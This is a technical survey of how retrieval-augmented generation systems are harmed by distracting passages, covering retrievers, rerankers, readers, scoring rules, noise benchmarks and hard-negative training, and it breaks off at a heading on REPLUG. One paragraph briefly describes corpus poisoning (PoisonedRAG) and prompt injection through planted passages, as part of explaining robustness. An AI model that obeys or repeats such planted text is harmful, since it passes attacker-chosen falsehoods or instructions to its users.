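# Training retrieval-augmented generation to ignore distracting evidence

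## Retrieval-augmented generation and the parts that can be trained

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by searching a collection of documents and giving the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The collection might be Wikipedia, a company's manuals or a body of medical papers. A language model working alone has only its stored knowledge, meaning what it can recall from training, which has gaps and goes out of date. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) coined the name and showed that replacing the collection with a newer one updates the system's answers.

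Search also returns unhelpful passages, some of which do harm. In *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, on 500 real search queries. It answered 23.6% correctly with no passages, but only 8.0% when every passage in its prompt lacked the answer. The bad passages kept the model from giving correct answers that it could otherwise have given from stored knowledge.

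### One question through the system

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) uses the question "What movie has the song on the road again?" The song is Willie Nelson's, and the film is *Honeysuckle Rose*.

The question goes first to the retriever, the component that searches the collection. A dense retriever, now a common kind, uses a neural network called an encoder to turn a text into a list of numbers, its vector (768 numbers in the retriever that Amiraz and colleagues used). Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The encoder processes all the passages once, in advance. When a question q arrives, the system computes its vector too and scores each passage d by the dot product of the two:

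score(q, d) = E_Q(q) · E_D(d)

The retriever returns a short list of passages, ordered by score. The collection it searches can be very large. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), for example, splits English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Older retrievers such as BM25 have the same input and output but compare words instead of vectors. With either kind, the score measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether it contains the answer, so a passage about the right song and the wrong film may score as well as one that contains the answer.

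The reranker reorders the short list of passages from the retriever but cannot add any that the retriever missed. Unlike the retriever, which computes separate vectors for the question and the passage, the reranker takes both as one input and can detect how their words relate. This is slow, so the reranker processes only the top of the list, which is the first 20 passages in Amiraz and colleagues' system.

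The next step is to choose which passages to pass to the model. Designers often fix the number in advance, say the top five. The order of the passages also affects accuracy. Cuconasu and colleagues gave Llama 2 one gold passage (a passage that contains or supports the correct answer) and 18 passages without the answer. It answered 38% of questions correctly with the gold passage next to the question, 23% with it at the far end of the prompt and 18% with it in the middle.

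The reader is the language model that writes the answer; many papers call it the generator. Its input is a single text made up of an instruction, the chosen passages and the question. It produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token y_i according to a probability

p(y_i | q, d_1, …, d_k, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

where the d's are the passages and the earlier y's are the tokens it has already written. All the passages enter on the same footing. Nothing in the formula marks one as evidence and another as clutter, so the reader has to make that distinction itself.

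Small readers sometimes fail to ignore distracting passages. The gold passage for the film question describes how the executive producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* approached Nelson about a song for the soundtrack. Amiraz and colleagues gave it to Falcon-3-3B, a model with three billion parameters, along with a second passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The model answered "Smokey and the Bandit II", even though the second passage denies that the song came from that film. The passage begins "Many people believe, though it's not actually correct", and its last sentence describes the connection as a popular misconception. When the researchers replaced it with a passage about other Nelson songs in other films, the same model answered correctly.

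The researchers had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the *Smokey* passage as a distractor, the usual term for a passage that does not support the correct answer but may lead the reader to a wrong one. The passage never went through a retriever, so the example shows what a bad passage can do to a reader but not how often a real search would return one.

### Four kinds of unhelpful passage

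Researchers use "noise", "irrelevant" and "distracting" loosely, and terminology often differs between papers. It helps to separate four cases.

A random passage is unrelated to the question. Cuconasu and colleagues picked theirs at random from Wikipedia, so a question about who owned the Millennium Falcon came with a history of Android versions.

An on-topic passage without the answer shares only the question's subject. For example, a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse might be paired with a passage about the colour of his first wife's horse. Retrievers constantly return such passages because they score by topical match. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on how confident a reader's answers should sound, divides them into passages about the same person or thing, passages about the same relation between other people or things, and passages on the same broad theme.

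A passage that contains a wrong answer, such as the *Smokey* passage, gives the reader something specific to repeat, even if it doesn't assert that answer as fact. Amiraz and colleagues generated versions that place the wrong answer in a hypothetical situation, deny it, or hedge it with "may have". Such passages can be hard to distinguish from text that is merely on topic, since a careless reader could also give the colour of Joséphine's horse as the answer.

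An attacker plants a passage to get a particular wrong answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that five such texts per question, hidden in a collection of millions, produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. Planted text can contain instructions instead of false facts, an attack known as prompt injection. A reader that copes with accidental near misses may still fail on text optimised to mislead it.

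### How the problem came to light

Some of the early evidence came from arithmetic problems, with no retrieval involved. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) took 100 school problems that the models of the day could solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now (24). The added sentence gives the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. Varying the topic, names and numbers in the added sentences produced 58,052 test problems. Of the problems that a model solved in their original form, it solved at most 18% with every version of the added sentence. This measure is harsh, because one wrong answer among hundreds of variants counts as failure, but it shows how unstable the answers were. Results depended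 on how much the added sentence's wording overlapped with the problem's, but little on the size of the numbers. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a more tightly controlled test of the same kind and still found that models were significantly sensitive to irrelevant context.

Cuconasu and colleagues studied which unhelpful passages reduce accuracy in RAG. With the gold passage alone, Llama 2 answered 56% of questions correctly. Adding one high-scoring passage without the answer before the gold one cut this to 43%, and adding 18 cut it to 38%. The researchers then took their distractors from ADORE, a retriever trained specifically to separate relevant passages from near misses. Accuracy with one distractor fell slightly further, to 41%, so a better retriever's mistakes can be more misleading even though it makes fewer of them.

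Their other result, that random passages seemed to help, drew more attention. Adding fourteen of them raised Llama 2's accuracy from 56% to 59% when the gold passage was next to the question, but random passages lowered its accuracy when the gold passage was at the far end. The headline gain of "up to 35%" comes from a separate test with ordinary retrieved passages and is a relative figure, equivalent to about seven percentage points.

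The harm from related passages has held up better than the benefit from random ones. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and reproduced both results under the original settings. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens and allowed the model to reply "NO-RES" instead of answering, and the software cut every answer off at 15 tokens. Many answers were marked wrong because they were cut short or because the model replied "NO-RES" even though the prompt contained the gold passage. In several set-ups this happened most often when the gold passage was alone, which made adding text look beneficial. With a proper chat format, a limit of 100 tokens and a simpler instruction, Llama 2 scored 81% on the gold passage alone and 79% with 14 random passages added, and four newer models also stayed level or dropped slightly. The benefit therefore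 looks mostly like an artefact of the prompt and the cut-off, although one of the newer models, Qwen2.5, still gained about two points under another wording.

Random text can also hurt performance. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that one random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over eleven tests from 77.8 to 70.8, while a distractor written to fit the question lowered it to 48.0. But in *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put strings of pseudo-words before questions to GPT-5.5 and found that overall accuracy changed by less than one point, although some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

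### Which part each approach changes

Lewis and colleagues trained two parts together. In one version of their system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p_retriever(z | x) · p_reader(y | x, z)

Both factors are part of the sum, so training the system to make correct answers more probable adjusts the retriever and the reader together, without labels for which passage was the right one. Within the retriever, training updated only the question encoder. The passage encoder stayed fixed because every change to it would require recomputing the vectors for the whole collection.

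Many later methods change only one part, often by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a pretrained model's parameters to make the desired output for each example input more probable. When that part is the reader, the input is a question with passages and the output is a written answer.

*RAFT* (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning; Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the reader on questions that come with distractors, and describes its method as "independent of the retriever used". Amiraz and colleagues also fine-tune the reader, using distractors they picked for being especially misleading. *MAIN-RAG* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes the selection stage without training anything. It prompts untuned language models to judge the passages from an existing retriever and drop the weak ones.

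Other researchers train the earlier stages. They usually train a retriever or reranker on gold passages and hard negatives, which are irrelevant passages that the retriever scores highly. Training teaches the model to score the gold passages above the rest. Researchers can also train a selector, a model that learns which passages to pass on or how many.

RAFT trains a model to write answers, which is the reader's job, but it is easy to mistake for a way to train rerankers. Sobhan and Haque (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation*, write that "RAFT trains rerankers to identify the best context". Yet each of their own training examples consists of a question, one chunk of text with the answer, two randomly chosen chunks without it, and a written answer with its reasoning. None of the examples involves ranking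 passages. To save computing resources, they used one fine-tuned model, Gemma-2-9b-it, first to pick three passages out of ten and then to write the answer. Their sentence describes how they used the model after training, but a newcomer who reads it as a description of RAFT will look for the improvement in the reranker rather than the reader.

If a developer trains only the reader, the passages retrieved for the film question stay the same, and training succeeds if Falcon answers *Honeysuckle Rose* with the *Smokey* passage still in its prompt. If the developer instead trains the retriever or filters its results, the *Smokey* passage may never reach the reader. The reader is still just as easy to mislead, so its accuracy depends on how often such passages reach it.

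## How distraction and robustness are measured

### Scoring the answer

Measuring distraction requires a rule for deciding which answers are correct. Suppose the reference answer to the film question is "Honeysuckle Rose" and a reader writes "It appeared in Honeysuckle Rose". Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals the reference, apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation, so it rejects this one. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, here 0.57 out of 1. Substring match accepts any answer that contains the reference. A language model can also judge whether the answer matches the reference in meaning.

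Exact match is unreliable for long answers. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) prompted eight reader models to reason step by step and labelled 1,288 of their answers by hand. The average correlation with the human labels was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge model, Qwen 2.5 72B. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the reader Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% by exact match and 89.0% by one of the judges. Exact match rejected some answers that differed from the reference by one character, such as "93.5%" for "93.5". *AB-RAG* (2026) reports similar cases, in which a model lost credit for adding a state's name to a correct answer.

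Substring match, by contrast, is too lenient. It accepts "either Honeysuckle Rose or Smokey and the Bandit II", so a reader that gives both the correct answer and the distractor still receives full credit. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, notes that substring scores also rise when a model's written reasoning mentions the reference answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) guards against this by passing any answer that contains a list or exceeds four words through a separate extractor, which never sees the reference answer, before applying strict matching. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) instructs its judge to reject "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as the names of Barack Obama's children, even though the answer includes both correct names.

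Language models used as judges also make mistakes. In Ho and colleagues' comparison, the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, had a correlation of only 0.65, and judges had more trouble with job titles than with numbers. *MemLens* had to correct for a judge that was lenient towards answers of one to three words.

A change in answer format can look like a change in robustness. Suppose a reader answers 80% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone and 70% with distractors added. It writes full sentences, which get longer when there is more to read. Exact match counts three quarters of its correct answers without distractors but only half with them, giving scores of 60% and 35%. If fine-tuning then teaches the reader to answer in two or three words and changes nothing else, exact match gives the true 80% and 70%. The measured drop in accuracy from distractors shrinks from 25 points to 10, although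 the reader is as easy to mislead as before. Fine-tuning on short reference answers often does change format, so a comparison between a tuned and an untuned reader needs a scoring rule that works for both short answers and full sentences.

### Loss from distraction and robustness gain

With the scoring rule fixed, the loss from distraction is a subtraction. If A is accuracy on a set of questions, then

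loss = A(gold only) − A(gold + distractors)

The robustness gain from a change to the system is the fall in that loss:

robustness gain = loss before − loss after

Suppose training raises a reader's accuracy from 80% to 86% without distractors, and from 70% to 78% with them. The loss was 10 points and is now 8, so the robustness gain is 2 points. Accuracy with distractors rose by 8 points, but 6 of those come from the reader having become better at the task in general. The same split holds for any such comparison:

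change in accuracy with distractors = change in accuracy without them + robustness gain

A developer may reasonably care most about the full 8-point rise, from 70% to 78%, since users encounter distractors and benefit from the rise whatever its cause. The split matters for claims about the cause. A paper that reports only the full rise has not shown that its training taught the reader to ignore distractors, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions might have produced most of the gain.

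The robustness gain can also be misleading on its own. If accuracy without distractors falls from 80% to 72% while accuracy with them stays at 70%, the loss due to distractors shrinks from 10 points to 2. This counts as a robustness gain of 8 points, even though accuracy did not improve with or without distractors.

Small gains are also hard to detect, because the calculation combines four accuracies, each with its own sampling error. If the four figures in the example came from separate samples of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the robustness gain would be about 2.6 points, which is larger than the two-point gain. Using the same questions for all four measurements usually reduces the error, but a gain of two points on one test set is still weak evidence.

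### The distracting effect of a single passage

Loss from distraction describes a reader and a test set. To find out which passages do the damage, Amiraz and colleagues score each one separately. They give the reader a question q and one irrelevant passage p, tell it to use only the passage, and tell it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage has no answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the reader does not decline:

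DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A score near 0 means that the reader model identifies the passage as useless, and a score near 1 means that it will almost certainly answer anyway. The calculation takes little compute because the model does not have to generate any text. The researchers put "NO-RESPONSE" into the prompt as the answer, run the model once and look up the probability it gave to the first token of that phrase.

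The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage scores 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Real searches also return distracting passages. One question was when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005, but the study's retriever and reranker returned a Wikipedia passage about a later dubbed version that began in September 2007. That passage scored 1.00 for all seven readers, and Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even with the gold passage in the prompt.

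The score rests on several assumptions:

- The passage must really be irrelevant. The researchers discard any passage that contains the reference answer, and any from which a separate model infers that answer.
- The reader must follow the instruction to decline. Falcon-3-3B often does not, so its scores crowd towards 1 whatever the passage says.
- The reader must decline in the expected words. One that starts with "I cannot" has declined, but the formula counts it as distracted.
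- The reader must not answer from stored knowledge. If it knows who wrote *Hamlet* and ignores the instruction, every passage about *Hamlet* gets a high score, however harmless.

Amiraz and colleagues account for stored knowledge by using the score to rank passages for the same question, since a reader's tendency to answer from memory should raise all the scores alike. This works for rankings but not for their fixed cut-offs, where a passage scoring above 0.8 counts as a hard distractor and one below 0.2 as a weak one. Some passages may score above 0.8 because the reader already knew the answer.

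Different readers rank passages similarly. The researchers found very high Spearman correlations (which compare orderings, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated) between the scores from their seven readers, which come from three model families and range from 3 to 70 billion parameters. They conclude that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage rather than the reader. This suggests that distractors found with a small model will also distract a larger one. But readers with similar rankings can still differ on whether a given passage passes a cut-off, as the *Smokey* scores show. One passage on the history of airbags scored 0.00 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.95 for Qwen-2.5-3B, so the label "hard distractor" should always specify the reader.

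### Testing the score with the gold passage present

A reader that answers when given only a bad passage might still use the gold passage when given both. Amiraz and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. They gave each reader the gold passage alone, then with one weak distractor, then with one hard distractor. They ran both passage orders and averaged the results to cancel out the effect of position. The two loss columns below apply the subtraction defined earlier to their results.

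| Reader | Gold only | With weak distractor | With hard distractor | Loss, weak | Loss, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
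| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors lower every reader's accuracy at least twice as much as weak ones do, so the score identifies the more harmful passages when good evidence is also available. Size helps only partly, since Llama-3.3-70B has over twenty times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-3B and still loses about half as much accuracy. With the gold passage alone, the larger model is slightly less accurate than the smaller one, so a test using only clean passages would not show its advantage. The study scored answers by substring match, which may understate all these losses because a reader that named both the right and the wrong answer got credit.

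### Noise ratios and the RGB benchmark

Real prompts usually contain several passages, and many tests vary the share of bad ones. The best-known example is the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), which Chen, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023). They generated its 600 base questions, half in English and half in Chinese, from recent news so that models could not already know the answers. For each question, they ran a web search and split the resulting text into passages that contain the answer and passages that do not. The passages without the answer are still on topic because they come from the same search.

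Each prompt contains five passages, and the noise ratio, which ranges from 0 to 0.8, is the share of them without the answer. On the English questions, the accuracy of ChatGPT (the 2023 model GPT-3.5) fell from 96.3% with no noisy passages to 94.7%, 94.0%, 90.0% and 76.0% with one, two, three and four. ChatGLM2-6B, a smaller model, fell from 91.3% to 57.3% over the same range. The models typically erred by giving information closely related to the correct answer. Asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, which was $18.76 billion, ChatGLM2-6B gave the $16.86 billion that Tesla earned from cars alone.

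As the noise ratio rises, the reader gets less good evidence as well as more distraction. The total stays at five passages, so each added noisy passage replaces a gold one. At a ratio of 0 the reader has five passages with the answer, and at 0.8 it has one. Part of ChatGPT's 20-point fall may therefore come from having less good evidence. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of extra evidence by giving readers up to five documents that all supported the answer, with no distractors. Documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, improved correctness by 17% to 47%, while extra copies of one document made no significant difference. RGB draws its passages from up to ten web pages per question, so readers probably lose some of that benefit as the noise ratio rises.

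Replacing retrieved passages at random makes distraction harder to measure, because it can also remove the gold passage. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), raising the replaced share from 10% to 30% cut the average F1 from 0.548 to 0.442. Over the same range, the share of questions with gold evidence still in the retrieved list fell from 0.711 to 0.561, so even a reader that ignored every distractor would have done worse.

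*RouteDRAG* (2026) has a cleaner design. It keeps the K items that a system retrieved and appends up to K/2 more from unrelated documents, which adds distractors without removing any evidence. Its distractors are easier to ignore than RGB's because text from an unrelated document seldom offers a plausible wrong answer. The best test would combine the two designs by adding on-topic distractors to a fixed set of gold passages, as the gold-plus-distractor experiment does on a small scale.

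*Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) still uses RGB for its controlled noise and range of tasks. The news in RGB dates from around 2022 and 2023, so newer models may have learned it in training. A high score from such a model at a noise ratio of 0.8 could therefore reflect stored knowledge as much as an ability to ignore noise. Ross and colleagues avoid this problem by using questions about fictional events, on which their reader models scored between 1% and 3% without documents.

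### UDCG: scoring a whole retrieved list

Developers also want to judge a retriever without running the reader on every list it produces. The usual measures come from web search, where a person reads the results. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on how high the first relevant passage ranks. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) divides each passage's relevance by log₂(i + 1), where i is its position, so that lower-ranked passages count for less. It then adds up the results and compares the total with that of the best possible ordering. In all three measures, an irrelevant passage contributes nothing, whether it is harmless or highly misleading.

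Trappolini and colleagues gave reader models one relevant passage along with either four weak distractors or four hard ones. The older measures would give both lists the same score, but Qwen-2.5-7B answered 87.8% of questions correctly with weak distractors and 78.7% with hard ones, while Llama-3.3-70B answered 90.3% and 83.5% correctly.

Their alternative is UDCG, short for Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain. It extends the distracting effect to relevant passages. Each passage gets a utility

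u(q, p) = R(q, p) · (1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p))

where R is +1 if the passage is relevant and −1 if it is not. A relevant passage earns more the more readily the reader finds an answer in it. An irrelevant passage gets its distracting effect with a minus sign. For a list of k passages,

UDCG = σ( (1/k) Σ u_i⁺ + (γ/k) Σ u_i⁻ )

Here u⁺ and u⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the utility, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The weight γ is 1/3 in the experiments, so a distractor subtracts a third as much as an equally strong relevant passage adds.

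The formula works only if u⁻ keeps its minus sign, that is, u⁻ = min(u, 0). Mathematicians often define the "negative part" of a number as a positive magnitude, so that the negative part of −0.9 is 0.9. Under that definition, distraction would raise a list's score because of the plus sign in front of γ. Keeping the minus sign fits the researchers' description of distraction as negative utility, and *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) also describes distractors in UDCG as making negative contributions.

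An invented example confirms this. A list of five passages has one relevant passage with utility 0.9 and four distractors. If each distractor has a distracting effect of 0.9, the sum inside σ is 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06, and UDCG is 0.485. If each has an effect of 0.1, the sum is 0.18 − 0.027 = 0.153, and UDCG is 0.538, so the less distracting list scores higher, as it should. If the sign of the distractor term were reversed, the more distracting list would score higher, at 0.603 against 0.552. With γ at 1/3, scores can only range from about 0.42 to 0.73, so a UDCG of 0.5 does not mean an even chance of a correct answer.

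To test UDCG, Trappolini and colleagues built ten lists of five passages for each question and ran a reader on each list. They ranked the lists by the reader's response, with correct answers first, then refusals, then wrong answers, and checked how closely each measure reproduced that order. Across six readers and five datasets, the Spearman correlations they report average 0.64 for UDCG, 0.58 for precision and 0.54 for nDCG. A version of UDCG with separate trained weights for each position also averages 0.64, so accounting for position added little.

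The paper claims an improvement of up to 36% over traditional measures, which it also gives as ten points over nDCG for the trained version. Ten points matches the printed correlations, but on an average of 0.54 that is a relative gain of about 18%. Precision, which is much simpler, already has a higher correlation than nDCG. Only part of the improvement comes from counting distraction. On Natural Questions, the average correlation is 0.55 for precision, 0.58 when relevant passages are weighted by how well the reader can use them, and 0.61 when distractors also count against the list.

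In a later and less favourable comparison, *Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) found that UDCG and plain MRR both averaged 0.448 with Llama-3.1-8B, and that UDCG did worse than MRR with Mistral-7B, at 0.349 against 0.378. They scored one list of ten passages per question and compared results across questions, whereas Trappolini and colleagues compared different lists for the same question. Comparing across questions is harder for UDCG because some questions are easier than others and because a reader's stored knowledge can raise the utilities for one question and not another. UDCG therefore looks useful for choosing between lists for a given question, but unproven for predicting which questions a system will get right. Saleminezhad and colleagues' own best measure averaged 0.641 with Llama-3.1-8B, but it uses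 the reader's reasoning over the full list, including whether the reader declined to answer, so it comes close to observing the answer itself.

UDCG also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

### When no passage contains the answer

The loss from distraction covers only grounded questions, those whose passages include a gold one. On ungrounded questions, a good reader can either ignore the passages and answer from stored knowledge or decline to answer. A trivia assistant that can name the capital of France without the passages should probably do so whatever the search returned. A hospital system that must base every statement on a document should probably report that it found no supporting document. Neither system has been distracted, but most scoring rules treat one of these responses as a failure.

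Imagine 100 ungrounded questions and two readers. One always answers from stored knowledge and is right 40 times. The other always declines.

| Scoring rule | Always answers | Always declines |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for each correct answer | 40 | 0 |
| Credit for each refusal | 0 | 100 |
| +1 if correct, −1 if wrong, 0 if declined | −20 | 0 |

Published tests use all three rules. When Amiraz and colleagues measure accuracy on ungrounded questions, they ask for "a single concise answer" and credit any correct one, so answering from memory can score but declining to answer cannot. Their measure of distracting effect, however, treats any answer to such a question as a sign of distraction. Trappolini and colleagues accept an answer as correct only if the prompt contained a relevant passage, so a correct answer from memory alone gets no credit. A reader that learned to fall back on its own knowledge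 would therefore score higher on Amiraz and colleagues' accuracy measure and lower on Trappolini and colleagues' measure.

RGB applies both standards in separate tests. One supplies only noisy passages and counts refusals. The best English result in 2023 was ChatGPT's 45%, with a judge identifying the refusals. Counting only responses with the exact sentence that the prompt asked for lowered ChatGPT's rate to 24.7%, so matching a fixed phrase can miss many refusals. Another test supplies passages with false statements about facts the model has learned, and the model should identify the error and give the right answer from memory. ChatGPT answered 89% of those English questions correctly without passages and 9% with the false ones.

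Pham Van and Tran score a right answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and a declined question 0, and explain why no fixed policy is best everywhere. Let π be the share of cases in which the answer that the passages offer is right. A reader that always follows the passages averages 2π − 1 per question. A reader that always trusts its memory, and is right a share m of the time, averages 2m − 1. If π is 0.9 and m is 0.6, following the passages is best. If π drops to 0.4 and m stays at 0.6, trusting memory is best. If both are 0.4, the reader should decline. A system that cannot adjust to π will therefore do badly in some setting. Their experiments, which used facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) instead of text passages, suggest that untrained readers rely heavily on whatever evidence they are given. On questions that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered correctly by itself, it was right only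 8.2% of the time when shown false facts, even when it was allowed to use its own knowledge.

The scoring rule can change how large an improvement looks. Trappolini and colleagues compared two ways of picking five passages for Llama-3.2-3B, both of which put relevant passages first. When they filled the remaining places with the least distracting passages instead of those the retriever ranked highest, correct answers rose from 71.6% to 72.9%, refusals rose from 13.4% to 19.0%, and wrong answers fell from 15.0% to 8.2%. The gain is 1.3 points if the score is the percentage of correct answers, but 8.1 points if wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones.

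## Training retrievers and rerankers on what helps the reader

Trappolini and colleagues picked less distracting passages by scoring each one with a reader. This is practical for a short list but far too slow for a collection of millions. To get fewer misleading passages from the search itself, a developer has to train the retriever or reranker in advance. Most training teaches the model to rank passages by how well they match the question (relevance). Newer methods teach it to rank them by how much they help a given reader produce the correct answer (utility).

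### Contrastive training and hard negatives

A dense retriever usually starts as a general-purpose language encoder such as BERT, which has not learned to place questions near the passages that answer them. Contrastive training teaches this from examples. Each example has a question q, a passage p⁺ that answers it (the positive) and several passages that do not (the negatives). If s is the retriever's dot-product score, training adjusts the encoder to lower

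loss = −log[ exp(s(q, p⁺)/t) / Σ_p exp(s(q, p)/t) ]

The sum covers the positive and all the negatives, so the fraction is the positive's share of the total. The loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1. A smaller temperature t magnifies differences in score.

For the film question with t = 0.1, suppose the scores are 0.80 for the gold passage, 0.75 for the passage about Willie Nelson's other film songs, and 0.20 for a history of Android. These scores are invented. Their exponentials are about 2,981, 1,808 and 7.4, so the gold passage has 62% of the total and the loss is 0.48. The gradient that lowers each negative's score is proportional to its share, which is 38% for the Nelson passage and 0.15% for the Android one. The encoder therefore learns about 245 times as much from the Nelson passage. If the scores move to 0.85, 0.60 and 0.20, the loss falls to 0.08. With the Android passage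 as the only negative, the loss would have been 0.002 from the start, leaving almost nothing to learn.

Retrievers therefore need hard negatives. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) compares three kinds of negative: random passages, high-ranking BM25 results that lack the answer, and the positives of other questions in the same training batch. Its best model uses the batch positives plus one BM25 result per question. The batch positives take little extra computation because the encoder has already computed their vectors. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) explains that in a batch of 128 questions, each question gets 255 negatives (127 positives from other questions and 128 BM25 results).

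BM25 negatives stay the same throughout training and favour exact word matches. *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) contrasts them with ANCE, which takes negatives from the current top results of the retriever being trained and refreshes them as that retriever improves. Rerankers learn from similar examples, and their negatives are usually the top wrong results from an existing retriever or reranker.

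A hard negative is an irrelevant passage that the retriever scores highly, whereas a distractor is one that leads the reader to a wrong answer. A passage is often both, but not always. The Nelson passage would make a good hard negative, yet Amiraz and colleagues measured a distracting effect of at most 0.03 for six of their seven readers. Contrastive training treats two negatives with equal retriever scores the same way, even if only one of them would mislead the reader.

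### False negatives

The loss also treats every negative as irrelevant, even when it isn't. In MS MARCO, a widely used training set of Bing queries, annotators looked at a few passages per query and marked the relevant ones. Nobody judged the rest of the collection, so a passage that answers the question just as well can enter training as a negative. If the passage that scored 0.75 were a second account of how Nelson wrote the song for *Honeysuckle Rose*, training would push it away from the question because it matches so well. *ARHN* (2026) describes how such false negatives produce conflicting updates and make training less stable.

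False negatives, relevant passages labelled as irrelevant, are common in retriever training data. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini look for them in about 680,000 training examples and GPT-4o recheck the suspects. They found at least one in 326,301 of 485,823 MS MARCO examples, or 67%, although the paper's text gives 56%. The share was 33% for Natural Questions and 6% for HotpotQA. Relabelling these passages as positives raised average nDCG@10 (the ranking score for the first ten results) over 16 test collections from 0.508 to 0.515 for the retriever E5-base, and from 0.504 to 0.518 for a larger one based on Qwen2.5-7B. Deleting the passages instead gave 0.511 and 0.502, so much of the benefit came from using them as extra positives.

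Other remedies need fewer resources. *RocketQA* (2020) uses a cross-encoder, the kind of model that serves as a reranker, to check candidate negatives before training the retriever. Another filter discards any negative that scores above 95% of the positive's score. In RAG, if the gold passage scores 0.80, this filter removes every negative above 0.76, including a passage that names the wrong film, so the retriever isn't trained on some of the passages most likely to mislead a reader. When the training data includes reference answers, a developer can check whether a suspicious passage supports the answer and keep it as a negative if it does not.

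### Why better ranking leaves distractors near the top

If a reader receives five passages but only one or two in the collection answer the question, even a well-trained retriever has to fill the other places with irrelevant passages. Its remaining mistakes determine which ones it selects.

Amiraz and colleagues measured the distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the ranked list, meaning how likely a reader is to answer from such a passage instead of declining. They averaged this effect at each position over four sets of questions. With every retrieval method, the average was highest at the top and decreased down the list. Adding a reranker raised the average in the top five positions. The detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B, but the other readers showed similar trends.

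The reranker demotes passages that merely share the question's vocabulary, so the passages left at the top tend to mention the right person, the right kind of fact and a plausible date. These features also make a reader likely to answer from those passages, even when they are wrong. This fits the earlier result with ADORE, whose near-miss passages harmed the reader's answers slightly more than those of a weaker retriever.

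Reranking may still do more good than harm, because the averages cover only the irrelevant passages that remain. Suppose a reranker cuts the number of irrelevant passages in the top five from four to three and raises their average distracting effect from 0.3 to 0.4. The total stays at 1.2, and the reader gains a gold passage. Accuracy could easily rise, even though the remaining distractors are harder to resist on average.

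Ranking also doesn't determine how many passages to give the reader. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a small ranker and passed its top-ranked passages to Llama-3.1-8B. On HotpotQA, exact match fell from 38.4% with the top five passages to 32.9% with all 100, even though the 100 included those five.

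### REPLUG and the move to utility

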